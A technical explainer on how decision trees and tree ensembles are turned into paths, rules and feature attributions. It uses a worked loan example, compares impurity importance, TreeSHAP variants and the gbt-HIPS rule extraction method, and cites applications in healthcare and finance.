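# Explaining Tree-Based Models with Paths and Rules, and Using the Explanations in Healthcare and Finance

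## How a decision tree becomes paths and rules

A decision tree predicts an outcome by running a case through a sequence of tests. Each test concerns one feature, such as an applicant's debts or a patient's age, and sends the case down one of two branches. The last branch ends in a leaf, which holds the prediction. Lenders use trees to estimate who will repay a loan, and medical researchers use them to estimate who has a disease. Both mostly use tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, often several hundred, into a single prediction.

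A doctor or a refused loan applicant may want to know why a model gave its answer, and lenders often have a legal duty to give reasons. Anyone can follow the tests in a single tree from the top to a leaf, but an ensemble has hundreds of these paths for every case. Researchers disagree about how to turn them into an explanation, and even about what to call the task. Gonçalves and de Carvalho (2025) covered 70 studies in *A Review of Interpretability Methods for Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* and found that some authors treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while others define the two in contradictory ways.

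### How a tree splits the data

The standard algorithm for growing a tree is CART (classification and regression trees), which Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) describe step by step in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*. It starts with all the training cases at the root, the top of the tree. It tries every feature and every cut-off, keeps the split that best separates the outcomes, and repeats the search within each of the two new groups. Growth stops when, for example, a group is too small to divide.

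For a yes-or-no outcome, a common measure is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in a group that have the outcome. Impurity is 0 when every case turned out the same way and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the group is evenly mixed. The best split gives the two new groups the lowest average impurity, weighted by their size. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split available at each point and never revises it, even when a less informative first split would have allowed a better second one.

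A tree that grows unchecked can end with one training case per leaf, so that it fits the training data perfectly but may predict new cases badly. Analysts therefore tend to grow a deep tree and then prune it, balancing the error in the leaves against a penalty for each leaf. Wright and colleagues did this with data on 270 heart patients, pruning a deep tree from 16 leaves to six. The tree first splits patients by the result of a thallium stress test, which assesses blood flow to the heart muscle. Heart disease is present in 44% of all the patients and 74% of those with an abnormal result. A patient with an abnormal result and at least one major vessel colored on fluoroscopy, a form of X-ray imaging, reaches a leaf that predicts heart disease.

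### A loan example

A hypothetical lender has records of 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 240 (24%) defaulted. Its decision tree first splits applicants by whether their debt-to-income ratio is above 40%, which puts 500 on each side, and then by whether they missed a payment in the last year. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted default rate is 15% or more.

| Debt ratio above 40% | Missed payment | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate | Decision |
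|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 250 | 150 | 60% | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 250 | 50 | 20% | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 100 | 20 | 20% | Refuse |
| No | No | 400 | 20 | 5% | Approve |

Applicant A has high debt and a missed payment. Applicant B has high debt only. The lender refuses both.

A path is the sequence of tests an input passes from the root of a tree to a leaf. A rule is a path, or part of one, in the form "if these conditions hold, then this prediction". A's path gives the rule: if the debt ratio is above 40% and the applicant missed a payment in the last year, then the predicted default rate is 60%. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, write such a rule as a product of indicators, each equal to 1 when its condition holds and 0 when it does not:

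r(x) = I(debt ratio > 40%) × I(missed payment = yes)

The product is 1 for A and 0 for B. The order of the factors does not affect the product, so the rule, unlike the path, does not record the order of the tests.

A rule can stop before it reaches a leaf. Stopping after the first test gives "if the debt ratio is above 40%, then the predicted default rate is 40%", because 200 of the 500 applicants above that ratio defaulted. Friedman and Popescu take a rule from every node except the root, so a tree with t leaves gives 2(t − 1) rules, and the loan tree gives six.

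Coverage, precision and lift summarize how a rule performs on data. Coverage is the share of cases that satisfy the rule's conditions. A's rule covers 250 of 1,000 applicants, or 25%. Precision is the share of covered cases that have the outcome the rule states. With default as the outcome, A's rule has a precision of 150 out of 250, or 60%. Lift is precision divided by the overall rate of the outcome, here 60% / 24% = 2.5, so applicants who satisfy the rule default 2.5 times as often as applicants in general. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014), a paper on extracting rules from ensembles, uses the term frequency for coverage and reports error, which is one minus precision. It also measures a rule's length, the number of conditions, which is two for A's rule.

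The rule on B's path also covers 25% of applicants, but its precision is 20% and its lift is only 0.83, so applicants like B default less often than average. The lender still refuses them because their 20% default rate is above its 15% threshold, so it would be false to tell B that the reason was being riskier than most applicants.

Precision has a second meaning in this literature. *gbt-HIPS* (2021), a paper on explaining boosted trees, defines it as the share of covered cases that the model puts in the same class, regardless of what happened to them afterwards. By that measure A's rule scores 100%, since the lender refuses all 250 applicants it covers, even though the rule is wrong about 40% of them.

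### From one tree to several hundred

Single trees are weak predictors because they vary so much with the data. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) note in *SIRUS* that removing 2–3% of the training cases at random can produce a quite different tree. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave trees an A+ for interpretability but rated them good, not great, as predictors. He gave forests the A+ for prediction.

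A random forest reduces the variation by averaging. The algorithm draws a fresh sample of the training cases for each tree, with replacement, so that about a third of the cases are missing from any one sample. At each split it considers only a random subset of the features. Wright and colleagues give the reason for that second step. If each of B trees has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

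ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 500 trees, the variance is 0.501, and adding more trees cannot bring it below 0.5. Lowering ρ to 0.2 with the same 500 trees reduces the variance to about 0.202. Hiding some features at each split lowers ρ because it keeps a few strong features from dominating the top of every tree.

The forest's output is either the average of the trees' predictions or a majority vote, and the two can differ. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose predicted default rate is above 15%, and three trees predict 10%, 12% and 29% for one applicant. A majority vote would approve the applicant, but the average is 17%, so a lender using the average refuses. Two of the three paths behind that refusal would support approval if read alone.

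Boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In the simplest version, which minimizes squared error, the loan model could start by predicting 24% for everyone. The error is then +0.76 for each applicant who defaulted and −0.24 for each who repaid. A tree with one split, on missed payments, predicts the average error in each group, which is +0.246 for the 350 applicants who missed a payment and −0.132 for the other 650. The algorithm adds only a fraction of this correction, set by the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, A's prediction rises from 24% to about 26.5%, and the next tree fits the errors that remain.

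This makes boosted trees harder to interpret than the trees of a forest. A leaf in a forest holds a default rate or a class, which can be understood by itself, while a leaf in a boosted tree holds a correction whose meaning depends on all the trees before it. In classification, the correction is usually to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A path from the three-hundredth tree might therefore translate as "if the debt ratio is above 38%, add 0.02 to the log-odds of default".

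The number of rules is another obstacle. Friedman and Popescu's ensembles of 500 six-leaf trees contain 5,000 rules per ensemble. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) starts from 500 boosted trees of depth six, where depth is the number of tests on the longest path, and counts 32,000 rules. An applicant follows only one path per tree, but that still means 500 paths and up to 3,000 tests. *An Overview of Recent Interpretability and Explainability Approaches for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2026) argues that ensembles are also opaque partly by design, because random samples, random features and successive corrections are all meant to make the trees differ from one another. These differences improve the combined prediction, but they also spread the model's logic across the trees, so no single tree can represent the others.

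### Why a ranking of features does not explain a refusal

Many analysts rank the features instead of reading the paths. The usual score is impurity-based importance, also called mean decrease in impurity. It is convenient because, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, points out, it comes directly from the construction of the model. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) give the formula in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*. For each node that tests the feature, they multiply the fall in impurity by the share of cases that reach the node. They then add up these products in each tree and average the totals over all the trees.

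In the loan tree, impurity at the root is 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.3648. After the debt test, it is 0.48 in the high-debt half and 0.1472 in the other, an average of 0.3136, so debt's score is the reduction of 0.0512. The missed-payment test appears at two nodes, each reached by half the applicants. It lowers impurity by 0.08 among those with high debt and by 0.0072 among the rest, so its score is the average, 0.0436, and it ranks below debt.

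That ranking is the same for all 1,000 applicants, including the 400 whom the lender approves. It doesn't include cut-offs or show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. B's clean payment record lowers B's predicted rate from 40% to 20%, while A's missed payment raises A's from 40% to 60%, but the same score of 0.0436 covers both. Medical papers still use such scores to explain models' decisions. *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2026) aims to "interpret and justify" its classifiers' decisions, and it reports cumulative reductions in Gini impurity for its forest and boosted models.

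Even as a description of the whole model, the ranking depends on the order of the tests. If the missed-payment test comes first and the debt test second, the tree has the same four groups and makes the same 1,000 predictions, but the scores become 0.0298 for debt and 0.0650 for missed payments, which reverses the ranking. (A greedy algorithm with both features available would choose missed payments for the root, but a random forest could grow the lender's tree if the random draw at the root left that feature out.) Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, calls importance intrinsically ill-defined when features depend on each other or interact. Both happen here: applicants with high debt miss payments more often, and a missed payment adds 40 points to their default rate, compared with 15 points for everyone else. The score is also statistically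 biased. Wright and colleagues report that it favors features with many possible split points, and *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems* (2021) attributes further bias to calculating the score on the same cases used to grow the trees.

Sutera and colleagues derived a version for single cases, which adds up the falls in impurity along the case's own path. For A it gives debt −0.115 and the missed payment exactly 0, because a group with 40% defaults and a group with 60% are equally mixed. Impurity measures uncertainty, but A's question is about risk, so a score can be specific to A's case and still not answer it. The loan tree is a harsh test of the method, though. In Sutera and colleagues' experiments on recognizing handwritten digits, the sizes of these scores correlated closely with those from methods that divide the prediction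 itself.

### What "path importance" can mean

Researchers who go back to the paths must decide which ones matter, but "path importance" has no single definition. It can mean the change in the prediction along a path, as when A's predicted rate goes from 24% at the root to 40% after the debt test and 60% at the leaf. It can mean the weight of a path fragment in one prediction. *gbt-HIPS* spreads the value of each leaf that A reaches over the tests leading to it, then adds up the weights of matching tests across trees. It can also mean the recurrence or weight of a rule across the ensemble. Bénard and colleagues, for example, count the share of trees that contain a given path. If 300 of 500 trees contained A's path, it would score 0.6 for every applicant, whereas the other two measures vary by applicant.

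Usage is even looser outside these three. *Boosted Random Forests for Predicting Treatment Failure of Chemotherapy Regimens* (2025) multiplies the class probability at a leaf by the number of cases there, which would give A's rule a score of 150. In *path_boost* (2026), "path importance" concerns paths through graph-structured data, not decision paths. A path's reported importance is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

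Researchers take five main positions on what to do with the paths. Feature attribution divides one prediction into amounts credited to each feature, often using Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders in which the features could be revealed. Fragment methods find the few tests that most influence one prediction, among the paths behind it, and join them into a single rule. Rule extraction replaces the whole ensemble with a short set of ranked rules that makes its own predictions. Some researchers are stricter and accept only sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of feature values that fix the decision whatever the other features are. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) showed that even in a single tree, a path can be arbitrarily longer than such a set. Others prefer to fit a small tree or rule list that people can read from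 the start, rather than explain a large ensemble.

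## Dividing a prediction among the features on its paths

Feature attribution avoids the need to read hundreds of paths. It gives each feature one number, positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it, and the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. A's predicted default rate is 60% and the average is 24%, so an attribution for A divides 36 percentage points between the debt and the missed payment. In an ensemble, an analyst can attribute each tree's output separately and combine the results, so even 500 trees give only one number per feature.

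The scores are also in the same units as the prediction, so analysts can pool them over many cases. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2020) uses this to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, dividing the model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features. When the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through the data, the change was not apparent in the overall error but was visible in the scores for room 6. The same check exposed a real, unnoticed fault in the hospital's electronic records.

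### Following the path

The simplest attribution method comes from Ando Saabas, who released it as a Python package called treeinterpreter. For each test on a case's path, it credits the tested feature with the resulting change in the average prediction. For A, the average rises from 24% to 40% after the debt test and to 60% after the missed-payment test, so debt contributes 16 percentage points and the missed payment 20.

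Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, found a flaw in this method: a feature's score can fall when the model changes to rely on it more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate the flaw with two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough, with a quarter of the cases in each leaf. The original tree tests fever first and predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. For a patient with both, the average prediction rises from 20 to 40 after the fever test and to 80 after the cough test, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. The revised tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. Cough now matters more, so the tree tests it first. For the same patient, the average rises from 25 to 50 after the cough test and to 90 after the fever test, so cough's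 score drops from 40 to 25.

The flaw in Saabas's scores comes from the order of the tests. Suppose a tree predicts 1 when three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds for half the cases that reach its test. The average prediction starts at 0.125 and rises to 0.25, 0.5 and then 1 as the tests are passed, so the last test gets four times the credit of the first, even though the three conditions are interchangeable. Lundberg and colleagues found in 2020 that Saabas's scores get closer to scores that don't depend on order as the number of trees grows, so the flaw is worst in small ensembles.

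### Averaging over every order

Shapley values remove the dependence on a single order by averaging over all of them. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and let M be the number of features in the full set N. The Shapley value of feature i is

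φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to the features already known. With two features there are two orders, and each has a weight of ½.

In the fever example, cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35 when the model is revised, as it should. Lundberg and colleagues showed the original tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common choice was an equal division, which matches the Shapley values.

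The main theoretical argument for Shapley values is a theorem that they are the only attribution with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a feature's score never falls when its effect grows (consistency), and a feature that never changes v gets zero (missingness). But the theorem takes v as given and doesn't specify how to calculate the model's expected output when a feature is unknown. Most of the disagreement about Shapley values for trees is about that choice.

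### How TreeSHAP works

A tree cannot run a test on a missing value. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm handles this in two ways. The path-dependent variant sends the case down both branches and weights each branch's prediction by the share of training cases that took it. For A, v is 0.24 with nothing known and 0.60 with both features known. With only the debt known, A follows the high-debt branch and v is 0.40. With only the missed payment known, A goes down both branches of the debt test, and v is ½ × 0.60 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.40. Debt therefore adds 0.16 if it comes first and 0.20 if second, an average of 0.18. The missed payment also gets 0.18.

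With 100 features, this calculation would need v for 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. TreeSHAP gets the same result in one pass through each tree:

1. For each feature on the way to a leaf, it records two numbers. The first, o, is 1 if the case passes all the tests on that feature and 0 if it fails any. The second, z, is the share of training cases that took those branches.
2. As it goes down the tree, it tracks how much weight from subsets of each size reaches the current branch. It keeps the sizes separate because the Shapley weights depend on them. If a feature appears twice on a path, it merges the two entries.
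3. At the leaf, it removes one feature at a time to find the weight w of the subsets without it. It then adds w × (o − z) × the leaf's value to that feature's score.

With two features, w is the average of the other feature's o and z. On the path to A's own leaf, o is 1 and z is 0.5 for both features, so each gets 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.225. The other leaves contribute too:

| Leaf | Default rate | Added to debt | Added to missed payment |
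|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, missed payment | 0.60 | +0.225 | +0.225 |
| High debt, none missed | 0.20 | +0.025 | −0.075 |
| Low debt, missed payment | 0.20 | −0.060 | +0.040 |
| Low debt, none missed | 0.05 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Total | | +0.180 | +0.180 |

A's scores thus depend on three paths that A did not take. Saabas's method uses only the path that A took.

A path has at most D features, where D is the depth of the tree, and removing each one takes up to D steps. For T trees with L leaves each, the running time is therefore O(TLD²). An ensemble of 500 trees with depth six and 64 leaves takes on the order of a million steps per case. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

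The interventional variant fills in missing features from a background dataset instead. It combines A's known values with the other values of each background case, runs the model on each combination and averages the results. If the background is all 1,000 applicants, 35% of whom have a missed payment, v for debt alone is 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.34, not 0.40. The value for the missed payment alone is still 0.40. Debt is now credited with 0.15 and the missed payment with 0.21.

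### The same predictions from a different tree

Like the impurity scores, the path-dependent scores change if the lender's tree tests missed payments first. A follows the missed-payment branch, where 250 of 350 applicants have high debt, so v for the missed payment alone is now 0.486. For debt alone, v is 0.34. Debt's score falls to 0.107, and the missed payment's rises to 0.253.

| Method | Debt tested first: debt / missed payment | Missed payment tested first: debt / missed payment |
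|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 0.160 / 0.200 | 0.114 / 0.246 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.180 / 0.180 | 0.107 / 0.253 |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | 0.150 / 0.210 | 0.150 / 0.210 |

The difference comes from the branch weights. When debt is at the top, the tree stores how often high-debt applicants miss payments, but not how often applicants who missed a payment have high debt. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore accounts for the correlation between the two features in only one direction, which depends on the layout of the tree. If the features were independent, both layouts would give the same scores.

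Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), at the US lender Discover Financial Services, proved the general point with a counterexample in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*. They built two trees that compute the same function of two features, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features differently for at least 27% of cases. They chose the numbers so that the first splits of the two trees reduce impurity almost equally, which means that training could produce either tree.

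A large ensemble may reduce the problem because its trees test features in different orders. A forest with equal numbers of the two loan trees would give A 0.144 for debt and 0.216 for the missed payment, close to the interventional scores, but a forest won't necessarily have an even mix.

Interventional scores depend only on the background and the model's inputs and outputs. The choice of background matters a great deal for applicant B, whose predicted rate of 20% is below the average. With all 1,000 applicants as the background, B's high debt gets +0.0875 and the clean payment record gets −0.1275. The total is −0.04, and a negative total does little to explain a refusal. With the 400 approved applicants as the background, whose rate is 5%, debt gets +0.15 and the payment record gets 0. Both sets of scores are correct, but only the second compares B with people who got a loan.

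### Which variant to use when features are correlated

Filom and colleagues describe interventional scores as "true to the model". A feature that the model never uses gets a score of exactly zero, even if it is closely correlated with one that the model uses. However, the hybrids can be unrealistic. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, the method may combine a patient's pregnancy with the sex of a male background patient. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) cite earlier arguments that such cases make explanations unreliable and open to manipulation.

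The alternative is to average only over cases that resemble the one being explained. These conditional scores are "true to the data". Half of the high-debt applicants missed a payment, so the expected default rate given only A's high debt should be 40%, not the interventional 34%. But a conditional score can credit a feature the model doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one it does. That may suit a researcher studying what a measurement reveals about a disease, but it doesn't explain well how a lender's model reached its decision.

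Li and colleagues use the path-dependent variant as a convenient approximation to the conditional one, but it is not reliable. The true conditional scores for A are 0.137 for debt and 0.223 for the missed payment, and neither loan tree gives them. Filom and colleagues show that the path-dependent calculation does not converge to either the conditional or the interventional values, even with very large datasets. Lundberg and colleagues themselves presented the same recursion as an estimate of the conditional expectation in 2018 and of the interventional one in 2020.

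The better arguments for the path-dependent variant are that it is fast and needs no background data. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, call it the most widely used variant for these reasons, but acknowledge that it can explain equivalent trees differently. It is also the variant built into XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. But according to Filom and colleagues, the documentation of the separate shap package lists the interventional variant as the default. Two analysts can therefore get different scores from the same model even if neither has made a mistake.

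Another option is to group correlated features and score each group as a whole. Every method here gives A's debt and missed payment 0.36 together, but the group score doesn't show how much each contributed.

### What newer algorithms change

The practical reasons for using the path-dependent variant have weakened. Small background samples make the scores less accurate, but the original interventional algorithm goes through every background case for every prediction, so Lundberg and colleagues used only 200 in their experiments. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) note in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* that the shap package uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background.

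Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, removes this limit by turning each leaf into a weighted logical rule. Suppose it compares A with one approved applicant. The hybrid reaches the 60% leaf only if both the debt and the missed payment come from A, so the rule is 0.60 × (debt AND missed payment), and a simple formula gives each feature 0.30. The hybrid reaches the leaf for low debt and a missed payment only if the missed payment comes from A and the debt level comes from the approved applicant, so the rule is 0.20 × (NOT debt AND missed payment), which gives −0.10 to debt and +0.10 to the missed payment. Background cases that pass and fail the same tests on a path produce the same rule, so the algorithm counts them together instead of processing them one by one.

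In a test using 100 trees of depth six and network-intrusion data, WOODELF explained about 3 million predictions against a background of about 5 million cases in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes, and Nadel and Wettenstein estimate that the shap package would have needed eight years. The number of combinations per path triples with each extra level of depth, from 729 at depth six to 43 million at depth 16, so the method suits shallow trees.

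Symmetric trees, a common type grown by the boosting program CatBoost, apply the same test across each level. Filom and colleagues use this symmetry to calculate interventional scores for every leaf in advance. For a model with 1,000 trees, this calculation took 51 seconds, and explaining 100 cases then took 0.068 seconds.

Quadrature-TreeSHAP speeds up the path-dependent variant instead. It treats each feature as known with probability p and averages over all p from 0 to 1, which reproduces the Shapley weights. On the path to A's leaf, debt's contribution at a given p is 0.60 × 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5p), which averages to the 0.225 in the table above. Longer paths give polynomials of higher degree, but Wettenstein and colleagues found that evaluating them at eight fixed values of p was accurate to the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

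Wettenstein and colleagues tested 12 XGBoost models. On an ordinary processor, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. It was also more accurate. As the trees grew deeper than 32 levels, TreeSHAP's rounding errors built up until its scores no longer added up to the prediction, but the new method's scores still did. They expected the new method to replace TreeSHAP in the XGBoost release after version 3.2.0.

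Li and colleagues had used the same mathematics in an algorithm called TreeGrad-Shap. They found that the numerical error of Linear TreeShap, a 2022 method that is faster than TreeSHAP in theory, could be up to 10¹⁵ times as large as TreeGrad-Shap's. An algorithm that is exact in theory can therefore still give wrong scores when run on a computer, although trees of depth six are much shallower than those on which TreeSHAP failed.

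*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set the largest acceptable error in advance, then calculates how many values of p are enough to stay within it. It covers any model that is a sum of products, including a tree ensemble written as a sum of rules. For a non-tree survival model with 396,065 features, a tolerance of one millionth cut the time per explanation from 311 seconds to 0.36. The guarantee does not cover rounding errors or errors from too small a background sample.

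These advances produce more precise scores with less computation, but people still have to choose which scores to compute. Quadrature-TreeSHAP still gives A scores of 0.18 and 0.18 with one loan tree and 0.107 and 0.253 with the other.

### Interactions, and what the scores leave out

A single score per feature hides the fact that a missed payment matters more for applicants with high debt. Shapley interaction values separate the effect of a pair of features from their individual effects. For features i and j, the starting point is

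∇ᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

which measures how much more the two features change the prediction together than they do separately. The interaction value is a weighted average of this quantity over all sets S of the other features. For A there are no other features, so with interventional values the interaction is 0.60 − 0.34 − 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.10. Each feature gets half. That leaves 0.10 for debt alone and 0.16 for the missed payment alone, and the four parts still add up to 0.36.

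Interaction values can reveal medically useful patterns. In a model of mortality risk, Lundberg and colleagues found that the difference in risk between men and women was largest at age 60. In a model of kidney disease, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high. But interaction values have the same weakness as the scores they refine. Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives A an interaction value of 0.04 for the original loan tree and 0.014 for the rebuilt one.

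Scores for groups of features take longer to compute than scores for single features. For pairs, TreeSHAP has to repeat its work for each feature. Quadrature-TreeSHAP computed pair scores 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, but it was slower than the existing GPU method in three of 11 tests. The number of scores is harder to reduce, because a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

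Scores that leave out interactions can be identical for models with different rules. Suppose one lender refuses applicants only if they have both high debt and a missed payment, and another refuses them if they have either. Both refuse applicant A, who has both problems. If a refusal counts as 1 and A is compared with an approved applicant who has neither problem, debt and the missed payment each get 0.5 at both lenders. But A could get a loan from the first lender by fixing either problem, and from the second only by fixing both. The interaction value differs, at +1 for the first lender and −1 for the second, but a rule with more conditions could require interactions among three or more features.

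The lender in the loan example is of the second kind, because anyone with either problem has a predicted default rate above its 15% threshold. A's scores of 0.15 and 0.21 do not show this, or what would happen if A paid off the debt. Subtracting debt's 0.15 from 0.60 gives a default rate of 45%, but the model would predict 20%, and the lender would still refuse. The scores also omit the 40% cut-off, and an applicant with a debt ratio of 41% gets the same scores as one with 90%.

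Li and colleagues prove a more general limit. A model with N features has 2ᴺ values of v, one for each subset, and an attribution compresses them into N numbers. With 10 features, 1,024 values become 10. Li and colleagues consider the task of finding the set of features that most supports a prediction, meaning that the prediction is high when only those features are known and low when only the others are. An attribution is linear if the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores, as with Shapley values. For any linear attribution and any model with more than three features, the scores are no better than a coin toss for comparing some pairs of sets. The theorem doesn't show how common such pairs are.

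TreeGrad-Ranker searches directly for the best set of features, and it ranked features better than Shapley values in the tests in the paper that introduced it. This requires giving up linearity, the property that lets TreeSHAP explain an ensemble one tree at a time. It still returns one number per feature, so an applicant would learn which features mattered most but not which conditions had to hold together.

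## Finding the most important path fragments behind one prediction

Some researchers explain each prediction with one short rule built from the paths that produced it. The rule supplies the cut-offs and combinations of conditions that attribution scores leave out. Hatwell, Gaber and Azad (2020) developed this approach for random forests in *CHIRPS*. They extended it to AdaBoost, an early form of boosting, in *Ada-WHIPS* (2020), which they tested on health data, and to gradient boosting in *gbt-HIPS*. All three methods use path snippets, which are single tests cut out of the paths.

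### Choosing the paths and scoring the tests

CHIRPS keeps one path from each tree that voted for the winning class. It then uses frequent pattern mining to find the tests that recur most often across these paths. Retailers use the same technique to find products that customers buy together. Frequency suits a forest as a score because every tree has an equal vote. In AdaBoost, more accurate trees have more weight, so Ada-WHIPS divides each tree's weight among the tests on its path.

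In gradient boosting, the correction in a leaf can be positive or negative. gbt-HIPS keeps only the paths whose leaf has the same sign as the ensemble's total, because the others "lose the election". But a boosted prediction is the sum of all the paths' corrections, including those the filter discards. If some paths add 1.5 to an applicant's log-odds of default and others subtract 1.2, the rule uses only the first group and ignores nearly as much evidence in the applicant's favor. The filter also uses a cut-off of 50%, where the log-odds are zero. Applicant B's default rate of 20% is a log-odds of −1.39, so the filter would keep the paths that lower B's risk, even though the lender refuses B. The lender would first have to compare the total with the log-odds of its own 15% threshold instead of with zero.

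The size of the leaf value is the path's weight. gbt-HIPS divides it among the tests using relative entropy, which measures how far each test shifts the mix of outcomes:

D(P‖P′) = Σₖ Pₖ log(Pₖ / P′ₖ)

Here P′ₖ is the share of cases with outcome k before the test and Pₖ is the share after it. (The published formula has a minus sign in front, which cancels in the next step.) If the leaf value is v and the path has m tests, the weight of test j is

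wⱼ = |v| × Dⱼ / (D₁ + … + Dₘ)

On A's path through the loan tree, D is 0.062 for the debt test (24% to 40%) and 0.081 for the missed-payment test (40% to 60%), so debt gets 44% of the path's weight and the missed payment gets 56%. For single cases, this improves on the impurity score, which gave the missed payment 0. But relative entropy is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a test raised or lowered the predicted rate. B's clean payment record lowers the rate, yet it would get 59% of the weight on a path that ends in refusal.

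The method then adds up the weights of matching tests across the paths. Boosted trees rarely repeat a cut-off exactly. One tree may split debt at 39.8% and the next at 40.3%, so gbt-HIPS groups nearby cut-offs with a histogram and treats each group as one test. Several other methods divide each feature at its quartiles beforehand, which can put boundaries where the model has none.

### Assembling the rule

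gbt-HIPS builds its rule with a greedy search:

1. It starts with an empty rule, which covers every case and has the model's own decision as its conclusion.
2. It tries the test with the highest weight. If the test raises the rule's reliability on the training data, it stays in the rule. Otherwise the algorithm discards it. Reliability is a version of precision that marks down rules covering very few cases.
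3. It works down the list until the rule reaches a target reliability or the tests run out.
4. It reverses each condition in turn and measures reliability among the cases just outside the rule. If reversing a condition makes little difference, the algorithm removes that condition.

The loan tree shows how the search can correct a misleading score. The empty rule has a precision of 60%, because the lender refuses 60% of all applicants. B's clean payment record comes first on the list, but the lender refuses only 250 of the 650 applicants with clean records (38%), so the search discards it. High debt comes next. The lender refuses all 500 applicants with high debt, so B's rule becomes "if the debt ratio is above 40%, then refuse". This rule is shorter than B's path and covers twice as many applicants.

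The method reports the finished rule with its coverage, its precision and how much precision falls when each condition is reversed. In an example from US census data, the model predicts that a person earns $50,000 or less. The rule's two conditions are that capital gains are below a cut-off and that the person is not married to a civilian spouse. The rule covers 53.8% of the training cases with a precision of 98.8%. Reversing the first condition lowers precision by 85.0 percentage points, and reversing the second lowers it by 39.4.

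### How gbt-HIPS compared with its rivals

*gbt-HIPS* compares its method with five others on nine data sets, including three on credit and one on fetal heart monitoring, using up to 1,000 held-out cases from each. Two of the five, Anchors and LORE, also give one rule per prediction, but they treat the model as a black box and probe it with artificial cases. The other three (inTrees, defragTrees and Bayesian rule lists) each produce one list of rules for all cases, and the first rule that applies to a case serves as its explanation.

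Across the data sets, the gbt-HIPS rules had an average precision of 85% to 98% and an average coverage of 16% to 75%. Anchors was slightly more precise, with rules of similar length. But gbt-HIPS had the largest share of rules with a reliability above 0.75 on all nine data sets, while some rules from competing methods covered no held-out case except the one they explained. Hatwell, Gaber and Azad devised the reliability measure, and their search maximizes it, so the comparison favors their method.

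The rule lists often had higher coverage, but partly because some of their explanations had no conditions. When no rule in a list applies, the list falls back on the most common class. This happened for 94% of the inTrees explanations on the census data and 81% of the Bayesian rule list's explanations on one of the credit data sets. The lists also disagreed with the model in 1% to 32% of cases. gbt-HIPS and Anchors always agree with the model on the case they explain, because they copy its decision into the rule's conclusion. This agreement is weak, since it would hold whatever conditions the rule contained.

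gbt-HIPS took between 1.3 and 25.7 seconds per explanation, depending on the data set. Anchors was faster on every data set and never averaged more than 1.7 seconds, while LORE took almost ten minutes on the census data.

### Why an important test may not decide the outcome

A high score shows that a test is common or informative on the paths behind a prediction, but not that the prediction depends on the test. Suppose every tree in a forest predicts refusal for applicants with high debt only if they also missed a payment, and for applicants with low debt only if their income is below $20,000. An applicant has high debt, a missed payment and an income of $15,000. The debt test is on every path behind the refusal, so its frequency is 100%. Yet high debt is not sufficient for the refusal, because the applicant would get the loan with a clean payment record. It is not necessary either, because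 the forest would still predict refusal based on income if the applicant had low debt.

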